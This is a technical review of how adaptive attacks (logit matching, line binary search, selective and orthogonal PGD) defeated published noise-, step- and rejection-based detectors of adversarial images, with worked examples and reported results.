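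Against PGD with a budget of 8/255, the test detected 99.1% of adversarial examples on the strongest CIFAR-10 network and rejected 0.2% of untampered images. It detected at least 99.6% on five ImageNet networks. An additional classifier trained on the same statistics predicted the original label, which brought the strongest CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack to 92.7%.

### What the guarantee covers

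Roth and colleagues say they give conditions under which the test is guaranteed to be effective, but their guarantee for the thresholds covers only the false positive rate. Even that guarantee is approximate on new images, since the rate reached 1.4% on one CIFAR-10 network and 1.9% on one ImageNet network.

They also prove three propositions about the features that the network computes just before the logits. The most efficient way to shift these features towards another class is along the difference between the two classes' weights. No shift that points away from this direction can change the label. Under a mild condition, a small enough gradient step on the image moves its features closer to a chosen target. None of the three propositions describes how an adversarial example responds to noise.

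Detection also requires that the attacker's change is not robust to noise. If it isn't, noise shifts the logits back towards the true class, and the test detects the attack when the shift is large enough. Roth and colleagues conjecture that common attacks meet this condition, and support the conjecture with experiments, but an adaptive attacker can look for changes that are robust to noise. Roth and colleagues also leave open whether any criterion could certify that the test protects a given network.

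They ran an adaptive attack that averaged the loss over 100 noisy copies of the image at each step of PGD, using the same noise as the test. This is EOT applied to the ordinary attack objective. They also tried computing gradients through the test itself, but averaging worked best. On the strongest CIFAR-10 network, the detection rate fell to 71.4%, with a false positive rate of 4.5%.

Roth and colleagues' detection rate of 71.4% looked like a large improvement, because Carlini and Wagner's adaptive attack had cut the rate for Feinman's dropout defence to 2%. But more than a quarter of the attacked images still passed Roth and colleagues' detector, although they wrote that even an attacker who knew about the defence could not evade it. The result also depended on their attack being close to the best available.

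### Why averaging over the noise was not enough

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen published defences, including the log-odds test, and circumvented all of them. For the log-odds test, they began by splitting the statistic into two parts. In the notation above, D_k = s₁ + s₂, with

s₁ = −E[L_k(x + η)] and s₂ = L_k(x).

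The first part, s₁, is large when the classifier often switches to class k under noise. The second, s₂, is large when the classifier is very confident without noise. An adversarial example passes the test only if the sum is small for every class k. The invented figures below show how different attacks affect the sum, for a test that rejects any sum above 3.

| Image | Lead without noise (s₂) | Average lead with noise (−s₁) | Statistic (s₁ + s₂) |
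|---|---|---|---|
| Untampered | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Minimal-change attack | 0.5 | −5 | 5.5 |
| PGD | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| PGD with EOT | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Adversarial example with ordinary logits | 10 | 9 | 1 |

A minimal-change attack gives the wrong class almost no lead, so noise easily reverses the label, and the test catches the attack because s₁ is high. PGD continues to raise the loss after the label has changed, so the wrong class ends up with a far larger lead than it would have on any ordinary image. Noise doesn't change the label in this case, but it reduces the lead by more than is usual for untampered images, so s₂ is high and the test catches this attack too.

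Roth and colleagues' attack used EOT, which dealt correctly with the randomness in the defence. EOT makes the wrong answer hold up better under noise, which lowers s₁. But the attack still optimised the wrong quantity, because each noisy copy contributed the ordinary loss, which rewards making the wrong answer's lead as large as possible. That objective doesn't keep the lead on the noise-free image down to a normal size, so s₂ stays abnormally high.

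### Logit matching

Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They pick an untampered image x_t from another class and use PGD to minimise

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²,

where z(x) is the list of all the logits. An ordinary attack tries to make the wrong class win by as much as possible. Logit matching makes it win by as much as it does for a real member of that class, so s₂ takes an ordinary value. The idea comes from earlier attacks that imitate another image's internal representation in the network.

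They tested logit matching on CIFAR-10 using Roth and colleagues' released code, again with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The classifier got every attacked image wrong. With one source of noise, the test detected 17% of them, compared with the 71.4% Roth and colleagues reported for their own adaptive attack. With ten sources, it detected only 10%. Each additional source is another chance to reject an untampered image, so the defender needs more lenient thresholds to keep the false positive rate fixed.

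The attack had not yet accounted for the noise. Tramèr and colleagues then applied EOT to the logit-matching objective, so that the logits also matched on noisy copies. The detection rate fell to 0%, and the classifier still misclassified every image. The test now rejected tampered images less often than untampered ones.

Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently devised almost the same attack. They match an image's logits to the average logits of a class instead of those of a single image. Their objective has one term for the image without noise and another for noisy copies, each with its own target average. They tested the attack on a different CIFAR-10 network with the same budget. The table gives the detection rates of the log-odds test at false positive rates of 1% and 5%, for noise of four standard deviations. Pixel values run from −1 to 1.

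| Attack | Noise of 0.01 | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 1 | Noise of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's loss | 38.2% / 55.4% | 96.6% / 99.9% | 96.1% / 98.4% | 96.9% / 98.6% |
| Same loss, averaged over clean and noisy copies | 29.0% / 51.8% | 3.6% / 48.8% | 58.4% / 69.2% | 77.6% / 88.2% |
| Matching average logits | 0.1% / 0.9% | 0.3% / 2.2% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

The middle row shows that averaging the ordinary loss sometimes nearly works. With noise of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, the test caught only 3.6% of these attacks. But it caught almost half when the defender accepted a false positive rate of 5%, and most when the noise was stronger. Matching the logits worked at every setting.

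Hosseini and colleagues then tried to repair the defence by replacing the thresholds with a small neural network trained to recognise tampering from the logits with and without noise. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught at least 99% of the standard attacks but at most 1.6% of the matching attacks. Training it on matching attacks raised its detection rate for them to 62.7%, but the rate dropped to 1.7% when they added the new detector's loss to the attacker's objective. Finally, they alternated for 25 rounds between attacking the detector and retraining it. The resulting detector caught 83.1% of the original matching attacks but only 2.9% of new attacks made against it.

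They conclude that logits cannot be used to detect adversarial examples. Their experiments support this for ordinary training, but they used a single network that had not been trained to resist attacks.

### When the classifier is already robust

Tramèr and colleagues leave open how well the log-odds test would detect attacks on an adversarially trained classifier. They expect logit matching to fail there, citing earlier evidence that an attacker can rarely make an image's logits match those of another class on such networks. They also leave open whether a better attack could include s₂ directly in its objective.

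He, Li and Song's OptMargin attack reduced the accuracy of region voting to 5%, even on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. This is only a partial guide to how a noise test would hold up, because the attack had no fixed limit on how much it could change an image.

Even if logit matching failed, the combination would still need testing against other attacks. Matching pushes every logit towards a chosen value, with and without noise, but evading the test only requires a wrong class to have the highest logit and the sum s₁ + s₂ to be below the threshold for each of the other classes. Many sets of logits meet these conditions without resembling the logits of any particular image, and an attacker may be able to produce some of them even when they cannot produce an exact match.

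## Does it help to reject decisions that are too stable as well as too unstable?

An attacker can pass a noise test by pushing an image further into the wrong class, as He, Li and Song did with OptMargin. The image may then be harder to move out of its class than an ordinary photograph, so a defender could treat unusual stability as suspicious too. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2019) built a detector on this idea in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*. The preprint lists Yu first, so some later papers cite the defence under Yu's name.

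Hu and Yu's team reported that the detector caught about half of the adversarial examples made by an attacker who knew how it worked, while rejecting a fifth of unaltered images. The following year, Tramèr and colleagues fooled the classifier on nearly every image with a simpler attack, and the detector caught none of their examples.

### Close to a boundary but hard to knock across it

Unaltered images usually keep their labels under random noise, even though a gradient attack can change the label with a tiny perturbation. Hu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Fawzi and by Shafahi, who argue that in very high-dimensional spaces almost every natural image lies near a decision boundary of any classifier. Hu and colleagues treat resistance to noise together with a nearby boundary as the sign of an unaltered image, and their detector checks for both.

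The noise test, which they call C1, adds Gaussian noise η to the input and measures how far the class probabilities move:

Δ = Σₖ |Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x + η)|,

where Fₖ(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to class k. Δ runs from 0, when nothing changes, to 2, when all the probability moves to other classes. The detector rejects the input if Δ is above a threshold. Hu and colleagues chose noise that barely affects the predictions on untampered images. On ImageNet its standard deviation was 0.1, or about 25 brightness steps. On CIFAR-10 it was only 0.01.

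The step test, C2, counts the steps a gradient attack takes to change the input's label, and the detector rejects the input if the count is too high. Hu and colleagues run a targeted version, which counts the steps to one chosen class, and an untargeted version, which counts the steps to any other class. On ImageNet, the targeted count stops at 200 steps and the untargeted count at 1,000. The detector accepts an input only if it passes the noise test and both step tests. Zhao and colleagues later used the same kind of count but treated a low count as suspicious.

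To show that the tests complement each other, Hu and colleagues attacked a standard network, ResNet-101, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs. An attack that ignored the detector produced images with a high Δ, so the noise test alone separated them perfectly from untampered photographs. The targeted step count did not distinguish the two groups. They then added a term to the attack that rewards a low Δ. After about 100 attack steps, Δ for the adversarial images began to overlap with the values for untampered photographs, and it later fell below them. The targeted step count began to climb at about the same point. By 400 attack steps, the middle ranges of the two groups' targeted step counts hardly overlapped.

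Hu and colleagues concluded that the criteria are "mutually exclusive" for an attacker, who can improve on one only by doing worse on the other. However, nothing in this attack limited the step count, so it kept pushing the images deeper into the wrong class. The experiment shows that an attacker who considers only the noise test will eventually fail the step test, but not whether the attacker could have stopped earlier and passed both.

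### An attack loss with four terms

Hu and colleagues then designed an adaptive attack on the whole detector. For a target class t, it searches within the budget for an image x′ that minimises

L = λL₁ + L₂ + L₃ + L₄.

The term L₁ makes the classifier choose the target class. An ordinary attack would push the probability of that class towards 1, which makes Δ larger than necessary. Hu and colleagues instead take the classifier's output on the original image and swap the probabilities of the predicted class and the target class. If the original output is 0.90 for "dog", 0.06 for "cat" and 0.04 for "ship", and the target is "cat", the attack aims for 0.90 for "cat", 0.06 for "dog" and 0.04 for "ship". L₁ is the cross-entropy between this list and the output on x′, a standard measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. Aiming for ordinary confidence was sensible, and it resembles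 the logit matching that later defeated the log-odds test.

L₂ is the average of Δ over many random draws of noise. Minimising it helps the image pass the noise test.

The other two terms deal with the step tests. A step count is a whole number, so it has no useful gradient. Hu and colleagues replace it with a single simulated step of size α:

L₃ = average over k ≠ t of CE( F(x′ − α·∇CE(F(x′), k)), k )

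L₄ = −CE( F(x′ + α·∇CE(F(x′), t)), t )

Here CE(F(x), k) is the cross-entropy loss for class k, which is small when the classifier gives k a high probability. To compute L₃, the attacker takes one gradient step from x′ towards a randomly chosen class k and measures the loss for k at the new point. L₃ is low if one step can reach any other class, so a low L₃ should mean a low targeted count. To compute L₄, the attacker takes one step away from t. L₄ is low if that step makes t improbable, which should mean a low untargeted count.

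The weight λ keeps the attack focused on fooling the classifier. Hu and colleagues set it to 2 on ImageNet and 3 on CIFAR-10, which made the classifier misclassify nearly every image. They gave the other three terms equal weight.

### What the detector caught

The main experiments used 1,000 images from each data set and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, so each pixel value could change by about 25 of 255 brightness steps. This is about three times the usual limit of 8, and the changes are often visible. Hu and colleagues ran the attack with two losses, the cross-entropy loss they associate with PGD and Carlini and Wagner's loss. They used three learning rates, which set the size of the attacker's steps. The table gives the detection rates on ImageNet at a false positive rate of 20%.

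| Attack loss and learning rate | Noise test alone | Targeted step test alone | Untargeted step test alone | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| PGD, 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| PGD, 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 0.01 | 68.2% | 43.6% | 15.4% | 68.8% |
| Carlini and Wagner, 0.03 | 10.3% | 80.0% | 4.2% | 71.8% |
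| Carlini and Wagner, 0.1 | 6.8% | 88.2% | 3.9% | 80.9% |

With small steps, the attack lowers Δ too little, and the noise test catches many of its images. With larger steps, it evades the noise test, but the targeted step test catches more. The lowest combined detection rate was 49.0% at a false positive rate of 20%, and 26.4% at a false positive rate of 10%. Rejecting inputs at random would catch 20% and 10% respectively, so the combined detector did clearly better than chance. Feature squeezing caught at most 0.3% of adaptive attacks on the same network.

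The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker, with worst cases of 37.4% and 18.7% at the same two false positive rates. Hu and colleagues explain that both of their assumptions fail on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-10 network tolerated only a tenth as much noise as the ImageNet network, and images with fewer pixels lie relatively further from the boundary. They advise using the detector only where both assumptions hold.

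Hu and colleagues also compared their detector with adversarial training, after a reviewer doubted that it could compete. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 0.03, the detector caught 84.0% of adversarial examples from the strongest PGD attack they tried, at a false positive rate of about 10%. They compared this with the 45.8% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network. The two figures come from different attacks, so the comparison depends on how strong Hu and colleagues' attack was.

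The detector caught about 98% of adversarial ImageNet examples at a budget of 0.03 and a false positive rate of 5% when the attacker did not know about it. At a budget of 0.1, it caught 89.6% of examples made with the PGD loss and 57.0% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's loss.

Checking an untampered photograph took about five seconds, nearly all of it spent on the untargeted step count. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too slow for practical use and that the false positive rate is high. They say the rate is high because Δ and the step counts vary widely among untampered images.

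### Was the attack as strong as it could be?

Hu and colleagues tried several variations on their attack. At a false positive rate of 10%, the worst-case detection rate on ImageNet was 41.8% with a budget of 0.03, and 34.2% for untargeted attacks. Since neither was below 26.4%, they suggested that their main attack might be the best possible gradient-based attack.

Another variation casts doubt on this. It dropped L₃ and L₄, the terms meant to help images pass the step tests, and attacked only the classifier and the noise test. The detector should therefore have caught more images. It did with the PGD loss, but with Carlini and Wagner's loss the detection rate fell at two of the three learning rates, from 48.2% to 35.3% and from 60.1% to 30.4%, so in those settings L₃ and L₄ had made the images easier to detect.

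Tramèr and colleagues doubted that gradient descent could minimise all four terms together. They suspected that L₁ would dominate and the other terms would hardly affect the final image. Even a sum of two terms can be hard to minimise without tuning the weight between them, and this loss has four terms and one adjustable weight. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) describes an attack that avoids such sums by following the gradient of either the classifier's objective or the detector's at each step.

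The terms also have very different scales. L₂ can never exceed 2, but L₃ is about 6.9 if the simulated step leaves class k with a probability of 0.001, as in an even split over ImageNet's 1,000 classes. L₄ has no lower limit, so the attacker can keep reducing it by making the target class less probable after the step, well past the point where the image would pass the untargeted test. L₃ is lowest when every other class is one step away, although the detector tries only one target class and allows as many steps as untampered images usually need.

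Hu and colleagues plotted the terms during an attack on ImageNet. L₁ fell steadily, and after 50 steps L₂ was back at the low value it had for the original image, but L₃ never became low enough. They took this as evidence of an inherent conflict between the tests. A poorly chosen loss would produce the same curve, so the plot doesn't show whether images that pass both tests don't exist or are just hard to find with this loss.

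### Approximate gradients

Hu and colleagues used BPDA to compute the gradients of L₃ and L₄. Tramèr and colleagues consider this a misuse, because BPDA's smooth approximations work only when the function is already almost differentiable.

A referee had raised a different objection before publication. In NeurIPS's published reviews of *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images* (2019), Reviewer 1 points out that every part of L₃ and L₄ is differentiable. The number of steps is not differentiable, but the loss after one simulated step is, and the attacker can compute its gradient by differentiating through the step. Tramèr and colleagues, by contrast, describe both terms as non-differentiable.

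Hu and colleagues used exact gradients for the final version of their paper. This took 31 seconds per image instead of 14, and the detection rate went up in five of the six settings. The lowest rate at 20% false positives was 53.6%, against 49.0% with BPDA. If the approximation had been the main weakness, exact gradients should have made the attack much stronger, so the problem was probably the loss itself or the way the attack minimised it.

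### The missing sign

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that, in the published results, the attack at a budget of 0.1 succeeded 8.5% of the time with the cross-entropy loss and over 32% of the time with Carlini and Wagner's loss. The choice between these losses usually changes the success rate by a few percentage points at most. They read the released code and found that its PGD left out the sign function.

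Without the sign, the attack multiplies α by the raw gradient, so the length of the step depends on how confident the classifier is. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier gives its chosen class a probability of p. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for that class is then, apart from its sign,

(1 − p) · ∇(z₁ − z₂),

where z₁ and z₂ are the two logits. At p = 0.6, the factor 1 − p is 0.4. At p = 0.9999 it is 0.0001, so the raw step is 4,000 times shorter for the same logit gradient. Tramèr and colleagues report that the cross-entropy gradient can have a size of 1 on an uncertain image and 10⁻⁵ or less on a confident one. The gradient of Carlini and Wagner's loss varies far less, which would explain why that attack did better.

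It is not entirely clear how much this weakened the adaptive attack. Hu and colleagues write that they ran all their attacks with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each gradient by the size of recent gradients, which would reduce the problem. Tramèr and colleagues say only that the PGD in the code neither takes the sign of the gradient nor normalises it. Hu and colleagues told them in correspondence that leaving out the sign was intentional.

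In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tested how using raw gradients affects attacks on one component of the detector, with 100 CIFAR-10 images and a perturbation budget of 0.031. Accuracy under attack was 77% with raw gradients and 50 steps, and 1% with normalised gradients and 100 steps. This comparison changed both the gradients and the number of steps, but a standard attack that normalises gradients and adjusts its own step size also reduced accuracy to 3%. The same attack with a different loss left accuracy at 68% because it failed to evade the rejection rule. These results cover a single component, so they do not show that a corrected PGD would also have defeated the combined detector.

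The detector's own step count had the same fault, and Tramèr and colleagues consider this the more serious problem. Hu and colleagues wanted the count to measure the distance to the boundary, but with raw gradients it also depends on the classifier's confidence. Two images at the same distance can need very different numbers of steps, because the steps start much shorter for the image that the classifier is more confident about.

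The untargeted count is affected most, because it raises the loss on the class the classifier is already sure of. The targeted count lowers the loss on an unlikely class, and that loss has a large gradient even when the classifier is confident. This fits what Hu and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, where many untampered images had probabilities so close to 1 that the untargeted attack took too many steps, so the threshold had to be very high. The untargeted step test detected none of the adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10 at any setting. Tramèr and colleagues think the detector would probably have worked better with the standard form of PGD.

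### Moving back from a confident example

Tramèr and colleagues agree that the step test would have stopped OptMargin. To defeat the combined detector, an attacker needs an image that keeps its label under noise but is close enough to the boundary for a gradient attack to change that label quickly. They abandoned the four-part loss and looked for such an image directly.

They first run 100 steps of PGD, with the sign, to produce an adversarial example x′ that the classifier labels wrongly with high confidence. Noise does not disturb it, but it takes too many steps to move out of its class. They then consider the straight line between the original image x and x′:

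x_α = α·x′ + (1 − α)·x.

The point x_α is the original image at α = 0 and the confident adversarial example at α = 1. Every point on the line is within the budget, because the change at x_α is α times the change at x′. The attack only has to find a point on the line that has the wrong label and passes all the tests.

In their first version, Tramèr and colleagues tried 1,000 values of α and checked each one against the detector. This often worked, but it took several minutes per image because every check of the step test runs its own attack. It also missed some solutions extremely close to one end of the line.

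The final version uses a binary search, starting at the midpoint between the original image and the confident example. If the image withstands noise but takes too many steps to change label, it is too deep in the wrong class, so the search moves it back towards the original. If it changes label quickly but fails the noise test, it is too close to the boundary, so the search moves it towards the confident example. The attack succeeds when the image passes both tests. If it fails both, the attacker randomly generates a new confident example and starts again. The update rule printed in the paper, combined with the paper's own definition of the line, moves the image in the opposite direction, which appears to be a mistake.

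The search must also keep the label wrong. The original image usually passes every test too, so a search optimised only to pass the detector could end at an image that the classifier labels correctly.

Ten checks narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line's length, and twenty to about a millionth. At the budget of 0.1 that Hu and colleagues had chosen, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, with a detection rate of 0% on both.

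According to the NeurIPS reviews, Reviewer 2 asked before publication what would stop an attacker from generating adversarial images until one passed the detector. Tramèr and colleagues' attack also checks images against the detector repeatedly, but it uses the reason for each rejection to decide where to search next. Hu and colleagues did run one black-box attack on the classifier and detector, the boundary attack, which needs no gradients. On ImageNet, it got past the noise test but had much more trouble once they added the step tests.

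### Why a passing image is likely to exist

A simplified model explains why the search succeeds so often. Suppose both tests depend only on an image's distance d from the decision boundary. The noise test accepts an image if d is at least a, and the step test accepts it if d is at most b, so the detector accepts distances between a and b. It has to accept most untampered images, so a must be smaller than b.

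A continuous path on the wrong side of the boundary can run from the boundary to a confident adversarial example whose distance is greater than b. Along any such path, the distance changes continuously from 0 to more than b, so at some point it must lie between a and b. At that point the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the image.

Suppose the boundary is flat, the noise has standard deviation σ, and the detector accepts distances from 2σ to 4σ. The original image lies 3σ from the boundary on the correct side, and PGD has produced a confident example 29σ past it, with the line between them running straight across. The binary search then makes four checks:

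| Share of the way from the original to the confident example | Distance past the boundary | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 13σ | Too stable, so move back |
| 1/4 | 5σ | Too stable, so move back |
| 1/8 | 1σ | Too unstable, so move forward |
| 3/16 | 3σ | Passes both tests |

The successful image is as far from the boundary as the original was, but on the other side, so in this model no test of distance could distinguish the two.

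The defender can narrow the interval by tightening the thresholds, but will then reject more untampered images. At a false positive rate of 20%, the interval still has to hold the distances of 80% of untampered images. Closing it completely would mean rejecting every image. An attacker can stop once an image passes both tests, although Hu and colleagues were right that an attacker who keeps improving on one test will eventually fail the other.

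### Where the argument could fail

Real detectors measure more than distance, and the interval may be missing on the attacker's side of the boundary even though it exists for untampered images. The noise test depends on how much of the surrounding space belongs to other classes, while the step test depends on the one route a gradient attack follows out. In a narrow pocket like those Bell and colleagues' measurements suggest, an image might have to be deeper than b before it withstands the noise. Every point up to depth b would then fail the noise test, every deeper point would fail the step test, and some might fail both.

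The targeted step test complicates this further because it counts the steps to a chosen class, which need not be the class of the original image. Moving an altered photograph of a dog back from "cat" towards "dog" brings it closer to the boundary between those two classes, but not necessarily closer to "ship". The count is also a whole number that can jump, so it could skip a very narrow interval between two neighbouring points. Because the noise is random, an image may also pass on one run and fail on the next.

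A small budget can also stop the attacker. If the original image lies a distance d₀ from the boundary, the attacker has to move it d₀ to reach the wrong class and at least a further distance a to pass the noise test. If the budget is less than d₀ + a, no point on the path is a successful evasion.

The re-evaluation by Tramèr and colleagues shows that these obstacles rarely mattered for the networks and large perturbation budget Hu and colleagues chose. When no point on one line passed, the attacker could try another line, and nearly every image had at least one that worked. The re-evaluation doesn't show how often the search would succeed on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255.

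In the same model, the upper limit does little against a well-informed attacker. With the noise test alone, the attacker needs a change of length d₀ + a. That length does not depend on b, so adding the step test does not increase it, and the attacker just stops before going too far. The length may even decrease, because a combined detector has to share its false positives among all its tests. The noise test then needs a more lenient threshold, which lowers a. In Hu and colleagues' results, for example, the noise test alone caught 58.5% of attacks on ImageNet that used the PGD loss at the lowest learning rate, while the combined detector caught 49.4% at the same false positive rate.

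Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether the detector would be more robust if it counted steps using the standard form of PGD. A better estimate of distance would catch more images that are too deep in the wrong class. But in the simplified model it would not remove the interval, because the detector would still have to accept untampered images at distances within it.

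## Why is it hard to write an attack objective for a classifier that can reject?

An evasion succeeds when the classifier gets the input wrong and the rejection rule accepts it. A gradient attack such as PGD can maximize only one quantity, so the attacker has to combine these two conditions into a single objective. A badly chosen objective can lead the search away from inputs that meet both.

An attack on an ordinary classifier must produce a wrong label and keep the change within the budget. The second condition is easy to enforce, because PGD moves each pixel value back into its allowed range. Avoiding rejection is harder, as Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues explain in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses* (2021), because the accepted inputs form an irregular set and there is no simple way to move an image to the nearest accepted input.

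### A worked example

Suppose the attacker controls only two numbers, u and v. Both start at 0 and can take any value from −1 to 1. The classifier gets the input wrong if u ≥ 0.5, and the rejection rule rejects it if u − v exceeds 0.2.

An attack that doesn't account for the rejection rule increases only u. It moves the input from (0, 0) to (1, 0), where u − v is 1 and the rule rejects it. The rule also rejects every misclassified point along the way, because v stays at 0.

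An attacker who knows the rule can subtract a multiple of u − v from the objective and climb

u − λ(u − v) = (1 − λ)u + λv.

With λ = 0.5, both numbers rise and the attack ends at (1, 1), a successful evasion. With λ = 2, the objective becomes −u + 2v and the attack ends at (−1, 1). The rule easily accepts that input, but the classifier classifies it correctly, so the attack fails.

The rejection rule stops the first attack completely, but that is not evidence of robustness. The point (0.5, 0.4) evades the defence and changes neither number by more than 0.5. The attacker would need a change of 0.5 to fool the classifier even without the rule, so the rule adds no robustness as measured by the largest change.

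### Ways to combine the two conditions

Let C(x) measure how well an input fools the classifier and R(x) measure the margin by which it passes the rejection rule. Both are at least zero when the attacker succeeds. In the example, C = u − 0.5 and R = 0.2 − (u − v). The table compares the main objectives in use. In the last row, C_t and R_t are the same measures for one chosen wrong class t.

| Objective | What the attack climbs | Failure it avoids | Failure it risks |
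|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | C + λR | Ignoring the rejection rule | One term outweighs the other |
| Switch, or selective steps | C while C < 0, otherwise R | Working on a condition that already holds | Each turn undoes part of the last |
| Orthogonal steps | As for the switch, but at right angles to the other gradient | Undoing earlier progress | No direction is left if the gradients are directly opposed |
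| One targeted attack per class | C_t, then R_t, for each wrong class t | Raising scores that don't affect the decision | The cost grows with the number of classes |

In the worked example, the weighted sum succeeds for any λ between 0 and 1, but an attacker facing a real network doesn't know the right range in advance. Bryniarski and colleagues add that the gradients change during the search, so λ has to suit the start as well as the end, and in the worst case no single value works throughout. At λ = 2, the attack far exceeded what one condition required and failed the other, which they call "perturbation waste".

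Sometimes no value of λ leads to a successful end point. Suppose the attack controls a single number, u, the classifier is wrong when u is 0.5 or more, and the rejection rule refuses anything above 0.7, as a rule against overconfident answers might. Apart from a constant, the weighted sum is then (1 − λ)u. Maximising it moves u up to 1 if λ is below 1, moves u down to −1 if λ is above 1, and leaves u at 0 if λ equals 1. In all three cases, u never stops between 0.5 and 0.7, where the classifier would be wrong and the input would be accepted.

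With a λ below 1 and small steps, the attack passes through that interval, so an attacker who checks every point will find a successful evasion. Pintor and colleagues found that the versions of PGD in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned only the last point, even if an earlier one had succeeded.

### Taking turns

An attack can avoid choosing the weight λ by pursuing one goal at a time. It changes the input to fool the classifier until the label is wrong, then to avoid rejection, and returns to the first goal if the label becomes correct again. Bryniarski and colleagues call this selective gradient descent. It also works when the two gradients differ greatly in size, whereas in a weighted sum the smaller gradient can have almost no influence.

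In the two-variable example, suppose each step changes a number by 0.1. Five steps against the classifier lead to (0.5, 0), which the rule rejects. The sixth step follows the rule's gradient, which lowers u and raises v, to (0.4, 0.1), where the classifier is right again. The seventh restores u to 0.5. Each such pair of steps gains only 0.1 in v, so the attack first succeeds after eleven steps, at (0.5, 0.3). One more step leads to (0.4, 0.4), where the classifier is right again. Keeping the best point found is therefore especially important when an attack switches between the classifier and the rule.

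Orthogonal projected gradient descent addresses this backtracking. When it is the classifier's turn, the attack removes the part of the gradient that affects the rule:

direction = ∇C − (∇C·∇R / ‖∇R‖²) ∇R.

On the rule's turn, C and R swap roles. In the example, ∇C is (1, 0) and ∇R is (−1, 1), so the direction is (0.5, 0.5). u and v rise by the same amount, so u − v stays at 0, and the attack succeeds after five steps.

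The method's published formula, read in the usual notation, projects the wrong gradient, so it would only rescale ∇C. The surrounding text makes clear that each step should be at right angles to the other gradient. *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024), which describes how to train a detector on attacks made against it, prints the same formula.

A step at a right angle to the other condition's gradient preserves that condition only if the step is small, because real gradients change as the image moves. Keeping only the signs of the direction, as ℓ∞ PGD usually does, can also mean the step is no longer at a right angle. In the one-variable example, the method can't take a step because ∇C and ∇R point in opposite directions, so removing the shared part leaves nothing. The plain switch succeeds there as soon as u reaches 0.5.

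Bryniarski and colleagues tested orthogonal steps on four published detectors, and selective steps on the first three:

- The honeypot defence trains the classifier with planted patterns that attacks tend to find, and rejects inputs whose internal activations resemble those patterns.
- Dense Layer Analysis trains a second network to recognise adversarial examples from the classifier's internal activations.
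- The Sensitivity Inconsistency Detector compares the classifier with a second one that includes a wavelet transform. It is a kind of instability test, which alters the decision boundary instead of the image.
- The steganalysis detector looks for unusual differences between neighbouring pixels.

Each attack targeted a randomly chosen wrong class. The table gives the share of attacks that reached that class and passed the detector, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps. The percentages in the column headings are false positive rates.

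| Detector | Original evaluation | Selective, 5% | Orthogonal, 5% | Selective, 50% | Orthogonal, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% | 50.5% | 93% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% | 44.1% | 16.3% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% | 49.1% | 76.6% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% | – | 54% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.031, close to the usual 8/255, every attack tested succeeded at least 99.6% of the time when the detectors' false positive rate was 5%. The steganalysis result is less direct than the others because that detector was rebuilt with a small neural network instead of the original ensemble of classifiers.

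Neither method is always better. Orthogonal steps did much better against the honeypot defence at the higher false positive rate, but selective steps succeeded more than twice as often against Dense Layer Analysis. An evaluation that tried only orthogonal steps at the smaller budget would have made Dense Layer Analysis look considerably stronger than it is. Bryniarski and colleagues advise against applying their attack to a new defence without first working out whether it suits that defence.

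### When a higher value means a better attack

An objective can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a more successful attack. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if it finds the highest value. Used alone, u is an inconsistent loss because (1, 0) scores higher than (0.5, 0.4), even though only the second is a successful evasion.

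The weighted sum with λ = 0.5 isn't fully consistent either. It gives the correctly classified point (0.4, 1) a value of 0.7, and the successful point (0.5, 0.5) a value of only 0.5. The attack succeeds because the very highest value happens to lie at a successful point. A consistent alternative is

min(C, 0) + λ · min(R, 0).

Each term stops rising once its condition holds, so for any positive λ the total is 0 for every successful evasion and negative for every other input. The choice of λ can still affect how easily a search reaches this maximum, and on a real network the search may get stuck before reaching it. Logit matching avoids the trade-off by aiming for a single set of logits that meets both conditions.

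*Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) used an inconsistent loss to evaluate a carefully designed defence. The defence has one detector for each class. Detector h_k learns to give high scores to genuine images of class k and low scores to images of other classes. During training, PGD alters the images from other classes to raise h_k as far as the perturbation budget allows. The training is asymmetrical because the images of class k stay unaltered.

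The individual detectors performed well under attack. On CIFAR-10, the first detector's AUC stayed between 0.920 and 0.923 when Yin and colleagues increased the attack from 20 steps to 500. In the version they call integrated, an ordinary classifier chooses a label k, and the system then uses only detector h_k, rejecting the input if its score is too low.

Yin and colleagues first attacked the combined system by adding an extra class for rejection, an approach that had worked against earlier detectors. They gave this class the logit

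(1 − H) · max z,

where H is the highest score from any detector of a wrong class and max z is the classifier's highest logit. The attack tried to make a wrong class beat both the true class and the extra class. It tended to get stuck, with the highest wrong-class logit switching between positive and negative while H stayed far below zero.

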